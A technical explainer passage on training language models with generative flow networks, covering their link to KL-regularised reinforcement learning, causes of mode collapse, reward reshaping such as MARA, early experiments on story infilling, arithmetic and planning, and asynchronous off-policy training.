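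### GFlowNets and entropy-regularised reinforcement learning

The connection extends beyond language models. Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning (RL) maximises the reward plus the policy's entropy, −E_π[log π], which is larger when the policy spreads its probability over more outcomes. In *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues (2023) showed how to recast GFlowNet training as entropy-regularised RL with a particular choice of reward.

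The required reward follows from the derivation above. When reward and entropy have equal weight and each action has only one possible result, the best policy samples each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. To satisfy the trajectory-balance equation, the total reward for a trajectory ending at x must be log R(x) plus the sum of log P_B over its steps. Without the log P_B terms, the policy would sample objects that can be reached by several trajectories too often.

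Two further papers from 2024 develop this link. Mohammadpour and colleagues, in *Maximum entropy GFlowNets with soft Q-learning*, construct a reward with which an existing entropy-regularised algorithm trains a GFlowNet. Deleu and colleagues, in *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments*, correct the reward for multiple routes and match GFlowNet losses with older ones from reinforcement learning. One of those older losses comes from path consistency learning, which Nachum and colleagues introduced in 2017. Path consistency learning estimates a value V for each state and requires that, along any stretch of a trajectory,

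V(start) = V(end) + Σ (reward − log π)

It then squares the difference between the two sides. If V is the logarithm of the flow through a state, and the rewards are the corrected ones, this loss is subtrajectory balance. Applied to a whole response, it is trajectory balance, with V(start) = log Z. So the squared loss that seems peculiar to GFlowNets has a counterpart in reinforcement learning that predates GFlowNets by four years.

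Text needs no correction for multiple routes because each text has only one, so the log reward is log R = βr + log π_ref. Adding the policy's entropy to the expected log reward gives βE_π[r] − KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is β times the RLHF objective with a KL coefficient of 1/β.

*Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) points out that the equivalence is with reinforcement learning that includes an entropy term in its objective, not with standard reinforcement learning. The equivalence is still useful in practice, as Tiapkin and colleagues found that ordinary entropy-regularised algorithms could compete with specialised GFlowNet losses on several sampling tasks, contrary to earlier reports.

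### The differences that remain

The largest difference is that many recipes for training reasoning models weaken the KL penalty or leave it out, as the developers of Olmo 3 did. Without the penalty, the objective is pure reward maximisation. Korbak and colleagues emphasise that the optimal policy then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, even if the reward is perfect and the policy has explored every possible text.

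A real run stops long before that point, however. In an idealised model, the log-probability of each response rises at a rate equal to its reward minus the current average reward. After training for a time t, the policy is then proportional to π_ref · exp(t · r). This is the reward-tilted target with t in place of β, which suggests that stopping early acts much like a KL penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) similarly reports that, in practice, explicit penalties often made little difference compared with stopping once the policy had reached a given KL divergence from its starting point.

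Actual training produces less variety than the idealised model because it draws common responses more often than rare ones. Of two responses with the same reward, the common one therefore tends to gain probability faster. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to the average-reward objective itself, with the KL penalty only counteracting it. Its remedy divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which produces outcomes in proportion to reward without any GFlowNet loss.

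Even a recipe with a KL penalty may have a different optimum. In the form that Zhu and colleagues give for GRPO, each sampled token adds a penalty of

π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

On average this equals the usual divergence, but its gradient does not. Differentiating it on samples from the current policy gives the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the forward divergence, in which the reference model supplies the average. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, mention this slip and derive the optimum for a forward penalty:

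π(y) = (1/β) · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

The constant Λ is larger than the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to 1. On the hard problem with β = 5, the optimal share of correct solutions is 80% under a forward penalty and 60% under the usual one. Responses with equal rewards still have the same relative probabilities as in the reference model.

The methods also use different values of β, and the published numbers are hard to compare. Kirk and colleagues' penalty corresponds to β = 20. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a KL coefficient of 0.001 as common, which means β = 1,000. Zhu and colleagues set β to 15, which seems much gentler, but they also divide the log-probabilities by the length of the response. Balance then requires

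log(π/π_ref) = |y| · (β·r − log Z)

where |y| is the number of tokens. Between two responses of 1,000 tokens each, the reward difference counts 15,000 times, not 15. They rescale the rewards within each rollout group as well, so the effective β changes from prompt to prompt. Taken literally, this GFlowNet-style target is closer to pure maximisation than that of a weakly penalised GRPO run. A few hundred updates may leave the policy far from it, so a measured gain in variety could have more to do with where training stopped than with the shape of the target.

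The last difference is in off-policy training, which uses responses from a source other than the current policy. The trajectory-balance loss is zero for every response when the policy matches the target, so its optimum doesn't depend on where the training responses came from, provided that the source can produce every possible response. A plain reward update lacks this property. Suppose that half the solutions in a stored collection are correct, and that the policy already gives correct solutions 60% of the time, which is the target share. Trajectory balance leaves the policy unchanged, while an update that rewards correct solutions and penalises wrong ones keeps pushing the share towards 100%. RLHF would also stop at the target if it subtracted the KL penalty from each response's reward, as Korbak and colleagues formulate it, and used the right baseline. The baseline matters here because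 its effect no longer averages out off-policy, so RLHF again needs an accurate log Z.

### Does reverse KL cover every mode?

According to Liu and colleagues, minimising the reverse KL divergence encourages a policy to cover all high-reward modes (distinct kinds of good response) in proportion. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view. It calls reverse KL "mode-seeking" and argues that the field has overlooked other divergences as a remedy for lost diversity.

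The second view comes from the textbook example of fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. Minimising reverse KL places the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it over both peaks and the gap between them. GX-Chen and colleagues object that this result depends on the bell curve having only one peak. A language model can represent many modes, so if training reaches the best possible policy, minimising either divergence reproduces the target. In their small simulations, both reverse and forward penalties produced policies with two modes at some penalty strengths and one at others.

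This answers the objection at the optimum, but training still has to reach the optimum. *MaD-RL* (2026) notes that forward KL becomes infinite when the policy gives zero probability to something the target includes, whereas reverse KL becomes infinite only when the policy includes something to which the target gives zero probability. Missing a mode therefore adds only a limited amount to reverse KL. If a problem has two equally good solution methods, A and B, the target might give each 50%, while the policy uses B once in a thousand attempts. The reverse KL is then 0.69, and losing B altogether would raise it by less than 0.01. The forward KL is already 2.76 and would grow without limit as the probability of B approached zero.

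The training signal is weak for the same reason. A group of eight rollouts includes B less than 1% of the time. When B is sampled, its residual is large (−6.2), but not large enough to make up for how rarely this happens. The average push on the log-odds of B is nearly thirty times weaker than when the policy uses B in 10% of its attempts, although the policy is now further from the target. In a group that contains only A, the true log Z would give a residual of 0.69, which shows that A is too common but not where the probability should go. Using a group average instead removes even that information.

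The claim that a generative flow network "covers all modes" applies to the optimal policy, and on-policy training may not recover a mode once it has become rare. RLHF with a KL penalty has the same weakness because its average update is the same. Liu and colleagues caution that their result about the optimum does not guarantee that training converges to it.

### When the target has only one mode

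GX-Chen and colleagues locate the main problem in the target itself. For any two responses, Z cancels from the ratio of their target probabilities:

log [ target(y₁) / target(y₂) ] = log [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] + β · [ r(y₁) − r(y₂) ]

Small differences in reward can therefore effectively eliminate good responses. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then with β = 1,000 the target favours the better one by a factor of more than 10⁴³. A reward model rarely gives two good responses exactly the same score, so a difference too small for a human reader to notice can make one of them vastly less likely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims that a KL penalty rules out collapse because the optimum gives every response a probability above zero. The probability is above zero, but a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³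 will never be sampled in practice.

When a verifier gives every correct answer the same reward, the second term vanishes, and the target keeps the reference model's ratio between any two correct answers, as in the earlier nine-to-one example. A lighter KL penalty therefore cannot make a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one.

When both terms matter, β determines which response is more probable. In one simulation, the more common mode had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 in the reference model, and the rarer mode had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. According to the formula, the two modes are equally probable at a KL coefficient of 0.132, or a β of about 7.6. As predicted, the trained policy switched from the common mode to the rare one between coefficients of 0.15 and 0.10. Both modes get a substantial share of the probability only within a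 narrow range of β.

Korbak and colleagues credited the KL penalty with preserving the original model's diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues put the β values and rewards that developers use into the same formula and reached almost the opposite conclusion.

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards of good responses so that the target treats them equally. It picks an anchor z, the response most likely under the reference model among those whose reward passes a threshold. Every response y that passes the threshold then receives the reward

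r̄(y) = r(z) + (1/β) · [ log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ]

The bonus is larger for rarer responses. It cancels the factor π_ref(y) in the target weight π_ref(y) · exp(β · r̄(y)), so every good response gets the same weight as the anchor.

The first test of MARA used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had to output 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for either. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run collapsed onto a single number, usually 1, which was more likely under the base model. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often, with no loss of accuracy.

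The experiment is stronger evidence for the remedy than for the explanation. With equal rewards, the target preserves the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so a strong initial preference for 1 could explain the runs that ended on 1, but the target cannot explain a run that ends on 2. Such runs suggest that the cause is the training process, in which chance fluctuations or the faster growth of common responses can eliminate an answer that the target would have kept.

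The second test used open-ended chat requests with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. GX-Chen and colleagues compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, another algorithm that scores responses against others for the same prompt. They measured quality with a reward model not used in training.

| Method | Reward, separate model | Word-level diversity | Diversity of meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
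| Base model | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse penalty | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward penalty | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved the reward and the variety of wording, but the variety of meaning fell below the base model's with every method. The counts of distinct answers have standard errors of about 0.25, so only the version with a forward penalty shows a clear gain in distinct answers.

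In the third test, on drug design, MARA modified the rewards of REINVENT, an established reinforcement-learning method for generating molecules. The average number of unique molecules scoring above 0.8 rose from 6,569 to 6,834 on one task and from 5,433 to 5,635 on another. The number of structurally distinct groups did not clearly rise on either task, and its average fell from 67 to 59 on the first. Evidently, giving every good molecule equal weight still gives larger families of molecules more of the total.

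The argument applies unchanged to GFlowNets. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* attributes the loss of diversity to the objective "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used", and a GFlowNet with the usual weight has the same target. With β = 1,000 and finely graded rewards, a perfectly trained GFlowNet would collapse as completely as perfectly trained RLHF. With equal rewards, it would reproduce the reference model's preferences. If a GFlowNet produces more varied text than a GRPO baseline, the cause must be a lower β, a different weight, training data from other sources, or training that gets closer to the same target. A comparison that changes several of these at once cannot show that the GFlowNet loss is responsible.

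In Hu and colleagues' experiment with random integers, the GFlowNet's advantage over PPO came from a target that gave every valid integer the same weight. A KL penalty for diverging from GPT-J would only have preserved the model's original skew towards some integers, but an entropy bonus would have given PPO the uniform target too.

A GFlowNet can also use MARA's target, by giving the same weight R to every response that passes the threshold. This is attractive for integers or short answers. For long text, removing π_ref from the weights of good responses is risky, because a verifier that checks only the final answer also accepts clumsy or incoherent solutions, which far outnumber clear ones. Zhu and colleagues start their derivation from a target without π_ref, but add it before training as a constraint to keep the policy close to the original model.

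## What did the first experiments on language models show?

Hu and colleagues first applied GFlowNets to pretrained language models in October 2023, in the same paper as the random-integer experiment. They were concerned more with a limitation of left-to-right generation than with repetitive assistants. A language model can score many texts that it cannot easily write. The tasks in this paper and in those that followed in 2024 are small by current standards, and other systems have since beaten most of the scores.

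### Easy to score, hard to sample

In one short story from the experiments, Jasmine has homework to do but no pencil, and she looks around the room for one. In the last sentence she decides not to do her homework. The task is to write the missing sentence in between. A model that writes from left to right chooses each word based on the words before it, so the ending does not influence the sentence it writes. But the same model can score any candidate sentence by computing the probability of the whole story with that sentence included.

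Let x be the beginning, a the ending and y the missing text, and let p stand for probability under the frozen language model. The distribution to sample from is the posterior:

p(y|x,a) = p(y|x) · p(a|x,y) / Σ_y′ p(y′|x) · p(a|x,y′)

A good y has to follow from the beginning and make the ending likely. If one sentence is ten times as likely as another after the beginning, but makes the ending a hundred times less likely, the posterior favours the other by ten to one. The numerator is easy to compute, but the denominator is a sum over every possible text, so sampling from the posterior one token at a time is intractable.

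Reasoning fits the same formula. If x is a question and a is its answer, then y is a chain of thought, the text in which a model works from the question to the answer. The posterior assigns high probability to chains that are plausible in themselves and make the correct answer likely.

The numerator can serve as the target weight R of a GFlowNet, with the denominator as Z. The numerator is also a reward-tilted target, in which p is the reference model, the reward is log p(a|x,y) and β is 1. RLHF with that reward and a KL coefficient of 1 would therefore have the same optimum.

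Older methods, such as Markov chain Monte Carlo, sample from such a posterior by searching. Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from a draft and makes a long series of random changes, accepting or rejecting each according to the weights. The search has to begin again for every new story. *Amortised inference* does this work during training instead. A network learns to produce approximate posterior samples directly, so each sample then takes no more computation than ordinary generation. The network may also generalise to stories or questions that were not in its training data. For story infilling, Hu and colleagues include both the beginning and the ending in the policy's prompt. For reasoning, they include only the question, because the answer is unknown at test time, and the answers in the training data affect the policy only through R.

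### The loss and the replay buffer

To train the policy, Hu and colleagues used the version of subtrajectory balance for text that may stop after any token. Write y₁:ᵢ for the first i tokens of a text, and π(y₁:ᵢ) for the probability that the policy writes exactly those tokens and then stops. For a text of n tokens, the loss is

L = Σ_{0≤i<j≤n} ( log [ π(y₁:ⱼ) / π(y₁:ᵢ) ] − log [ R(y₁:ⱼ) / R(y₁:ᵢ) ] )²

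Each term compares two possible stopping points in the same text. If the longer version has three times the weight of the shorter one, the policy should stop at the longer version three times as often. A text of 20 tokens gives 210 such comparisons, which all count equally.

The training texts came from three sources: the current policy, the same policy at a different sampling temperature (a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more frequent), and a replay buffer (a store of earlier texts). In the classification task, the buffer discarded its lowest-reward texts as better ones arrived. Hu and colleagues could also add good examples to the buffer before training, and their ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, suggest that this mattered a great deal.

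### Continuing sentences and filling gaps

In the first task, GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, had to write the sentence that follows a prompt. The training data were 1,000 prompts from web pages, 50 of them held out for validation. The weight was p(y|x)^(1/T) with a temperature T below 1, which favours sentences with a high overall probability under the base model.

Lowering the temperature of each word separately does not have this effect. Suppose the first word is A with probability 0.6, followed by any of ten equally likely endings, or B with probability 0.4, followed by only one. The B sentence has a probability of 0.4, and each A sentence has a probability of 0.06. At T = 0.5, a sampler that tempers whole sentences produces the B sentence 82% of the time. Tempering word by word produces it only 31% of the time, because A is still the more probable first word.

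Hu and colleagues sampled eight continuations per prompt and recorded the highest likelihood among them and the average distance in meaning between them. At low temperatures, the GFlowNet found more likely sentences than diverse beam search, the best of the standard decoding methods. With five times as many beams, diverse beam search found sentences of similar likelihood, but they were less varied. However, likelihood is a doubtful measure of quality because every extra word lowers a sentence's probability. The target therefore favours short sentences, and one published sample reads only "Please share."

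For story infilling, Hu and colleagues used a corpus of five-sentence stories and the smaller GPT-2 Large. They first fine-tuned the model on the whole corpus so that it could tell plausible stories from implausible ones, then trained the GFlowNet on 900 stories and tested it on 100 others. GPT-4 rated the coherence of the completed stories from 1 to 5. The average was 2.4 with prompting alone, 2.7 with supervised fine-tuning on the same 900 stories, 3.4 with the GFlowNet, and 4.3 with the original human sentences. BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to the human sentence, was 0.184 for the GFlowNet and 0.094 for supervised fine-tuning. In one supervised completion of the story about the pencil, Jasmine got an A on her assignment, while in the GFlowNet's completion she searched everywhere for a pencil. Many of the GFlowNet's other sentences were clumsy.

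Supervised fine-tuning learns from one correct sentence per story, whereas the GFlowNet also learns from the scores of its own attempts, which may explain much of the difference in their results. Neither task included PPO, so these experiments don't compare the GFlowNet with reward maximisation. Current assistants can write a story's missing sentence on request. A 2026 method that writes several words at a time follows on from the continuation result.

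### Classifying reviews and doing sums

The remaining two tasks used an instruction-tuned GPT-J with 6 billion parameters. In one, the model had to say whether a sentence from a collection of film reviews was objective or subjective. The GFlowNet learned to write a reason of at most five tokens, such as "about a factual event". At test time it wrote ten reasons, the base model gave a label after each, and the majority decided. Accuracy, in per cent, depended on the number of labelled examples:

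| Method | 10 examples | 20 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 61.3 | 61.8 | 65.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.3 | 69.1 | 89.7 |
| GFlowNet | 71.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| GFlowNet, then supervised fine-tuning | 75.2 | 78.7 | 89.9 |
| GFlowNet, buffer empty at the start | 64.7 | 68.7 | 77.0 |

In the fourth row, the base model also learns from the reasons the GFlowNet sampled, which amounts to one round of the expectation–maximisation algorithm. The GFlowNet did much better than supervised fine-tuning with 20 examples but no better with 50. Its lead also depended on the buffer, which Hu and colleagues had filled with reasons that the base model gave when prompted to explain known labels. When the buffer started empty, the GFlowNet did no better than supervised fine-tuning with 10 or 20 examples and much worse with 50. The reasons explain little. "About a movie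 review" was the most common one for subjective sentences and also among the top five for objective ones.

In the arithmetic task, the model had to add and subtract three or four numbers, with a calculator that accepts only two at a time. It therefore had to plan a sequence of calls, such as 9 + 4 = 13 and then 13 − 8 = 5. Training used 1,000 questions with answers, plus 50 worked solutions that went into the buffer. Sums with five numbers appeared only in the test. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

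| Method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 examples in the prompt | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet, 50 worked solutions | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |
| GFlowNet, 10 worked solutions | 58.6 | 52.3 | 20.2 |
| GFlowNet, none | 22.6 | 5.8 | 3.4 |

With the full buffer of worked solutions, the GFlowNet was far ahead, especially on sums longer than those it had trained on. Without any worked solutions, it did worse than PPO. Hu and colleagues suggest that good chains of calls are too hard to find without them. They attribute PPO's poor result partly to a badly specified reward, since PPO's outputs got high scores from the base model without making valid calls to the calculator.

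The comparison with PPO does not isolate the effect of the GFlowNet loss. PPO learns from its own recent samples and has no replay buffer. The targets also differed. The GFlowNet's target sharpened during training until it was proportional to R², while PPO used an adaptive KL penalty whose coefficient started at 0.2, which corresponds to β = 5. Supervised fine-tuning is the stronger comparison, because it learns directly from worked solutions. With only ten worked solutions in its buffer, the GFlowNet solved 52% of the four-number sums, while supervised fine-tuning solved 20%.

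This result is long out of date as a measure of what language models can do. Olmo 3 Think solves nearly all of GSM8K's word problems, which require reading and several steps of arithmetic.

### Reasoning as a flow through steps

In *Flow of Reasoning*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) changed the unit of generation from the token to the reasoning step. One of their tasks is BlocksWorld, a planning puzzle in which a hand moves coloured blocks between stacks. A state is an arrangement of blocks, and an action is a sentence such as "pick up the red block". Different sequences of actions can lead to the same arrangement, just as different sequences can build the same molecule, so the backward policy is no longer trivial. Yu and colleagues set it to be uniform over the states that can lead directly to the current one.

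Each route to an end state is a separate plan here, whereas for molecules the different routes to an object are a nuisance. The trajectory-balance equation gives each plan a probability proportional to the weight of its end state times the backward probabilities along the way. A uniform backward policy therefore gives probability to alternative plans even when they end in the same arrangement. The model can also divide its probability between different end states. In one puzzle, an orange block is on a blue block, which is on a red block, and the goal is to have red on blue. The hand can put the blue block on the table or on the orange block before moving the red one. The trained model chose the two plans with probabilities of 47% and 46%.

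To avoid estimating log Z, Yu and colleagues used the variance loss that Zhang and colleagues had brought to GFlowNets. The weight for a plan was 100 if it reached the goal, plus a smaller reward for each action according to how confident the language model was in it:

R = 100 · success + λ · Σ ( −1 / log p(action) )

Under this formula, a failed plan made of actions with very high probability can outweigh a successful plan. With λ = 1.5, the value used for BlocksWorld, an action with probability 0.5 adds about 2 to the weight, but one with probability 0.99 adds about 149.

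Training on the policy's own samples was also not enough to find good plans, so the training data included random actions, earlier plans from a replay buffer, and the results of a local search. The local search takes the best plan in a batch, removes the last steps and completes it again at random.

The main model was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues measured accuracy with Pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k samples is correct. They measured diversity as the average number of different correct solutions per solved problem, so the lowest possible value is 1. The baseline in the table is prompting for 1D-ARC, a set of puzzles about transforming rows of coloured cells, and supervised fine-tuning for every other task.

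| Task | Training examples | Samples per problem | Solved, % | Baseline, % | Diversity | Baseline diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld, 6 steps | 15 | 40 | 78.4 | 34.7 | 1.33 | 1.04 |
| Game of 24 | 20 | 20 | 48.0 | 29.0 | 1.30 | 1.18 |
| Rubik's Cube, 2 × 2 | 15 | 10 | 10.9 | 1.8 | 1.29 | 1.00 |
| 1D-ARC | 15 | 20 | 50.4 | 39.5 | 1.17 | 1.04 |
| GSM8K | 50 | 4 | 57.4 | 52.7 | 1.26 | 1.13 |

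In a sixth task, PrOntoQA, each question has only one valid chain of logic, so there was no diversity to measure. After training on 50 examples, the model reached the correct conclusion on 89% of questions about familiar topics, the same as STaR, a method that fine-tunes a model on its own successful solutions. On new topics, the model scored 63% and STaR scored 50%.

The gains in accuracy are large, but the gains in diversity are modest in absolute terms. On BlocksWorld, 40 samples gave on average one extra solution for every three problems solved. The ablations also suggest that the GFlowNet objective accounts for only part of the improvement. Without local search, accuracy on the six-step puzzles fell from 78% to 54%, and without the rewards for individual actions it fell to 47%. Yu and colleagues ran the token-level method of Hu and colleagues on the same puzzles. It solved 41%, about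 as many as supervised fine-tuning with its best sampling method (42%). PPO solved 25%, but it differed from the full GFlowNet method in exploration as well as loss, and the GFlowNet method took almost four times as long to train.

In the paper's own comparison, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini already beat these accuracy figures, solving 94% of both the six-step BlocksWorld puzzles and the Game of 24 problems. A GFlowNet-trained Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters came close on BlocksWorld, at 90%. GFlowNet training compared better on diversity in that task, where o1-mini scored only 1.05. In the Game of 24, however, GPT-4o solved more problems than the GFlowNet-trained Llama (59%) and found more solutions to each (1.61), with no fine-tuning for variety. On GSM8K, Olmo 3 Think solved 93% of problems in a single attempt, while the GFlowNet solved 57% in four.

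### Preference pairs

These experiments needed a score for every text the policy produced. *GDPO* (Kwon, Matsunaga and Kim, 2024) removed this requirement by training a GFlowNet on stored pairs of responses, one preferred by people and one rejected, as DPO does. Its detailed balance loss keeps only those comparisons in the loss above that are between neighbouring stopping points (j = i + 1). The reference model sets the weight of each partial response, partly through its probability of stopping there, and a further term at the end favours the preferred response. As written, that term is the logarithm of zero for a rejected response, so a working implementation has to replace the zero with a small positive number.

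Kwon and colleagues trained OPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on 170,000 comparisons of assistant dialogues and 90,000 comparisons of summaries. GPT-4 judged each output against a reference answer. Diversity is the average distance in meaning between samples, multiplied by 100. For dialogue, the results were:

| Method | Sampling temperature | Win rate, % | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
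| GDPO | 1.0 | 43.7 ± 9.0 | 69.0 |
| DPO | 1.0 | 51.8 ± 1.9 | 35.3 |
| DPO | 1.2 | 46.7 ± 1.8 | 42.8 |
| DPO | 1.5 | 20.6 ± 13.2 | 50.8 |

GDPO's outputs were about twice as diverse as DPO's. Raising DPO's temperature did not make its outputs as diverse, even at 1.5, where its text became incoherent. The standard errors of the win rates are too large to tell whether GDPO's responses were really worse. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that GDPO performed poorly on summaries.

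At temperature 1, GDPO scored 69 for diversity, against 54.6 for plain supervised fine-tuning. GDPO's target is the fine-tuned model's distribution tilted towards preferred responses, and such a tilt would normally reduce diversity. The gap shrank at lower temperatures: GDPO scored 50.0 against 47.2 at 0.8, and 42.4 against 40.4 at 0.6. Most of the extra diversity therefore comes from unlikely tokens, which lower temperatures suppress. GDPO preserved diversity that DPO lost, but there is little sign that it added useful diversity beyond that of the fine-tuned model.

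GDPO did not sample from its own policy during training, and Kwon and colleagues left the comparison with PPO in that setting to future work. Later, larger projects by Zhu and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues returned to scoring newly sampled responses.

### Short texts and scarce data

The outputs in all these experiments were short. Hu and colleagues capped missing sentences at 25 tokens and arithmetic solutions at 20, the longest BlocksWorld plans in the main tests had six actions, and GDPO's dialogue responses averaged 69 tokens. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. Over that length, small differences in log-probability add up, credit assignment becomes harder, and randomly completing the last few steps is unlikely to repair a failed solution. The early experiments did not test whether training stays stable with such long outputs.

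The small training sets also favour a method that can learn from its own attempts. With only 15 solutions, supervised fine-tuning has few examples to learn from, and in the film-review task it caught up when given 50 examples. But when Yu and colleagues varied the amount of training data on 20 BlocksWorld problems, supervised fine-tuning stayed behind at every size they tried. For models with 70 billion parameters or more, they compared the results only with prompting, so the experiment does not show whether supervised fine-tuning or PPO would have gained as much from the larger model.

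### Several ways to build a sentence

Most later work on language models still generated text token by token, so each text could be produced in only one way. *Flow of Spans* (Xue, Song and colleagues, 2026) lets the model append whole phrases from retrieved documents as well as single words. The same sentence can then be built in many ways. For example, "the cat sat down" can be built from "the cat" and "sat down", or from "the", "cat sat" and "down". The backward policy therefore matters again, as it does for molecules. *Flow of Spans* gives equal probability to every phrase in the vocabulary that could have been added last.

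Xue and colleagues built the system on GPT-2 and trained it on Wikipedia articles. On MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text matches the distribution of human text, it scored 31.7, compared with 29.6 for the token-level method of Hu and colleagues and 26.1 for CoG, an earlier phrase-based model without a GFlowNet. On legal text, which it had not seen in training, it scored 32.2, compared with 28.6 for the token-level method. It also repeated itself much less, scoring 92.5 against 65.7 on a measure of non-repetition. They credit the network of routes for these gains. To test that explanation, they removed all phrases from the vocabulary during training, but this removed both the phrases and the alternative routes, so the gain could come from either.

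## Can the model learn from text that its current version did not write?

In the experiments with sums and BlocksWorld, the policy learned partly from a replay buffer of older texts, which made good solutions easier to find. Larger projects can also save time by reusing old text, because generating new text is slow. A model has to finish a response before a verifier can score it, and *Part II* (2025), a paper on the training system ROLL Flash, reports that generation typically takes more than 70% of total training time. Response lengths also vary, so one very long response can leave most of the processors idle.

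In asynchronous training, some processors keep generating responses while others update the policy, so neither group waits for the other. But the policy has changed by the time a response is used in an update, so training is off-policy.

### What old responses do to the update

A policy gradient is an average over the current policy's responses. If the responses come from an older policy μ, the average is biased, because it counts each response as often as μ writes it. The standard correction multiplies each response's contribution by an importance weight, π(y|x)/μ(y|x). For text, this weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the current policy gives each token of a 1,000-token response a probability 1% higher than μ did, the weight is about 21,000; if 1% lower, it is about 1/23,000. According to *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), common policy-gradient methods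 fail on old data because such large differences in weight let a handful of responses dominate each update. PPO and GRPO limit the ratios by clipping them, which brings back some of the bias.

Trajectory balance needs no importance weights, because its optimum is the same for any source μ that can produce every response. The average loss is

L = Σ_y μ(y|x) · δ(y)²

where δ is the residual, so a different μ changes how much each error counts but not the policy at which all the errors vanish. Developers can therefore replay high-reward responses more often than others. In an uncorrected policy gradient, this would count the reward twice, once in the frequency of the response and once in the size of its update.

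This guarantee covers all possible responses, but a buffer holds only a few of them. Suppose a buffer for the four strings with weights 1 to 4 contains no bb. A policy that writes aa, ab and ba with probabilities of 10%, 20% and 30% has zero loss on the buffer if the estimate of Z is 10, and bb gets the correct 40%. But probabilities of 1%, 2% and 3% also give zero loss if the estimate of Z is 100, and bb then gets 94%. A few fresh samples could distinguish the two policies, because the second would almost always write bb. Recent responses are therefore useful even when the loss doesn't formally require them, because they show what the policy currently writes too often.

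A wrong estimate of Z also does more harm off-policy. An error c in log Z adds c · E_μ[∇log π] to the average gradient. This term is zero when μ is the current policy, but otherwise it is c times the gradient that supervised fine-tuning on the buffer would follow. The policy therefore imitates the buffer if the estimate is too low and moves away from it if the estimate is too high. For example, on the hard problem from earlier, a policy that has reached its target of 60% correct solutions might train on a buffer from the reference model in which only 1% are correct. An estimate that is too low then makes wrong solutions more likely, since they make up 99% of the buffer, and one that is too high pushes the share of correct solutions above 60%.

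Ordinary policy gradients have a similar problem with the baseline they subtract from the reward. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025) found in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that off-policy training works better when a lower baseline gives more weight to positive rewards than to negative ones.

The group average of log R − log π avoids a lasting error of this kind because, once the model matches the target distribution, the average equals log Z no matter which model wrote the texts in the group.

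### Searchers and a trainer

*Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2025) presents a training system, TBA, built on this property. Several searcher processes, each with a copy of the policy, write responses and store them with their rewards. A trainer process draws responses from a shared buffer and uses them to update the policy. Every k training steps, the processes pause briefly to add the new responses to the shared buffer and send the updated policy to the searchers.

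A setting m controls the age of the training data. With probability m, the trainer picks a response from the most recent exchange. Otherwise it picks from the whole buffer, where it can favour responses with high rewards. Responses in the buffer can be almost as old as the training run. Even with m = 1, the data are slightly old, because the searchers generate responses with the policy from the start of one period of k steps and the trainer uses them during the next. The policy being trained may therefore be up to 2k − 1 updates ahead of the one that generated the responses, or 19 updates when k = 10.

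The loss is the variance-based form of trajectory balance, which needs no separate estimate of Z. It has a single residual for a whole sequence, which makes training noisy. To reduce this noise, Bartoldson and colleagues used many responses per prompt, for example 20 where comparable methods use 4.

The mathematics experiment used RhoMath-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model that solved 40.3% of the GSM8K test after supervised fine-tuning. The main asynchronous baseline was Online DPO, which applies DPO to pairs of newly sampled responses that a reward function has ranked. On the same number of processors, TBA was 1.5 times as fast and its accuracy was 1.8% higher. Only VinePPO, a version of PPO that judges intermediate steps by sampling continuations from them, reached comparable accuracy, and it took nearly 50 times as long as TBA.

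In the preference-tuning experiment, the models summarised Reddit posts, and a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters evaluated the summaries. TBA trained about five times as fast as asynchronous Online DPO, but its summaries were hardly better. With the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, TBA and PPO both had a win rate of 86%, Online DPO had 85% and RLOO had 82%, all at nearly the same distance from the reference model.

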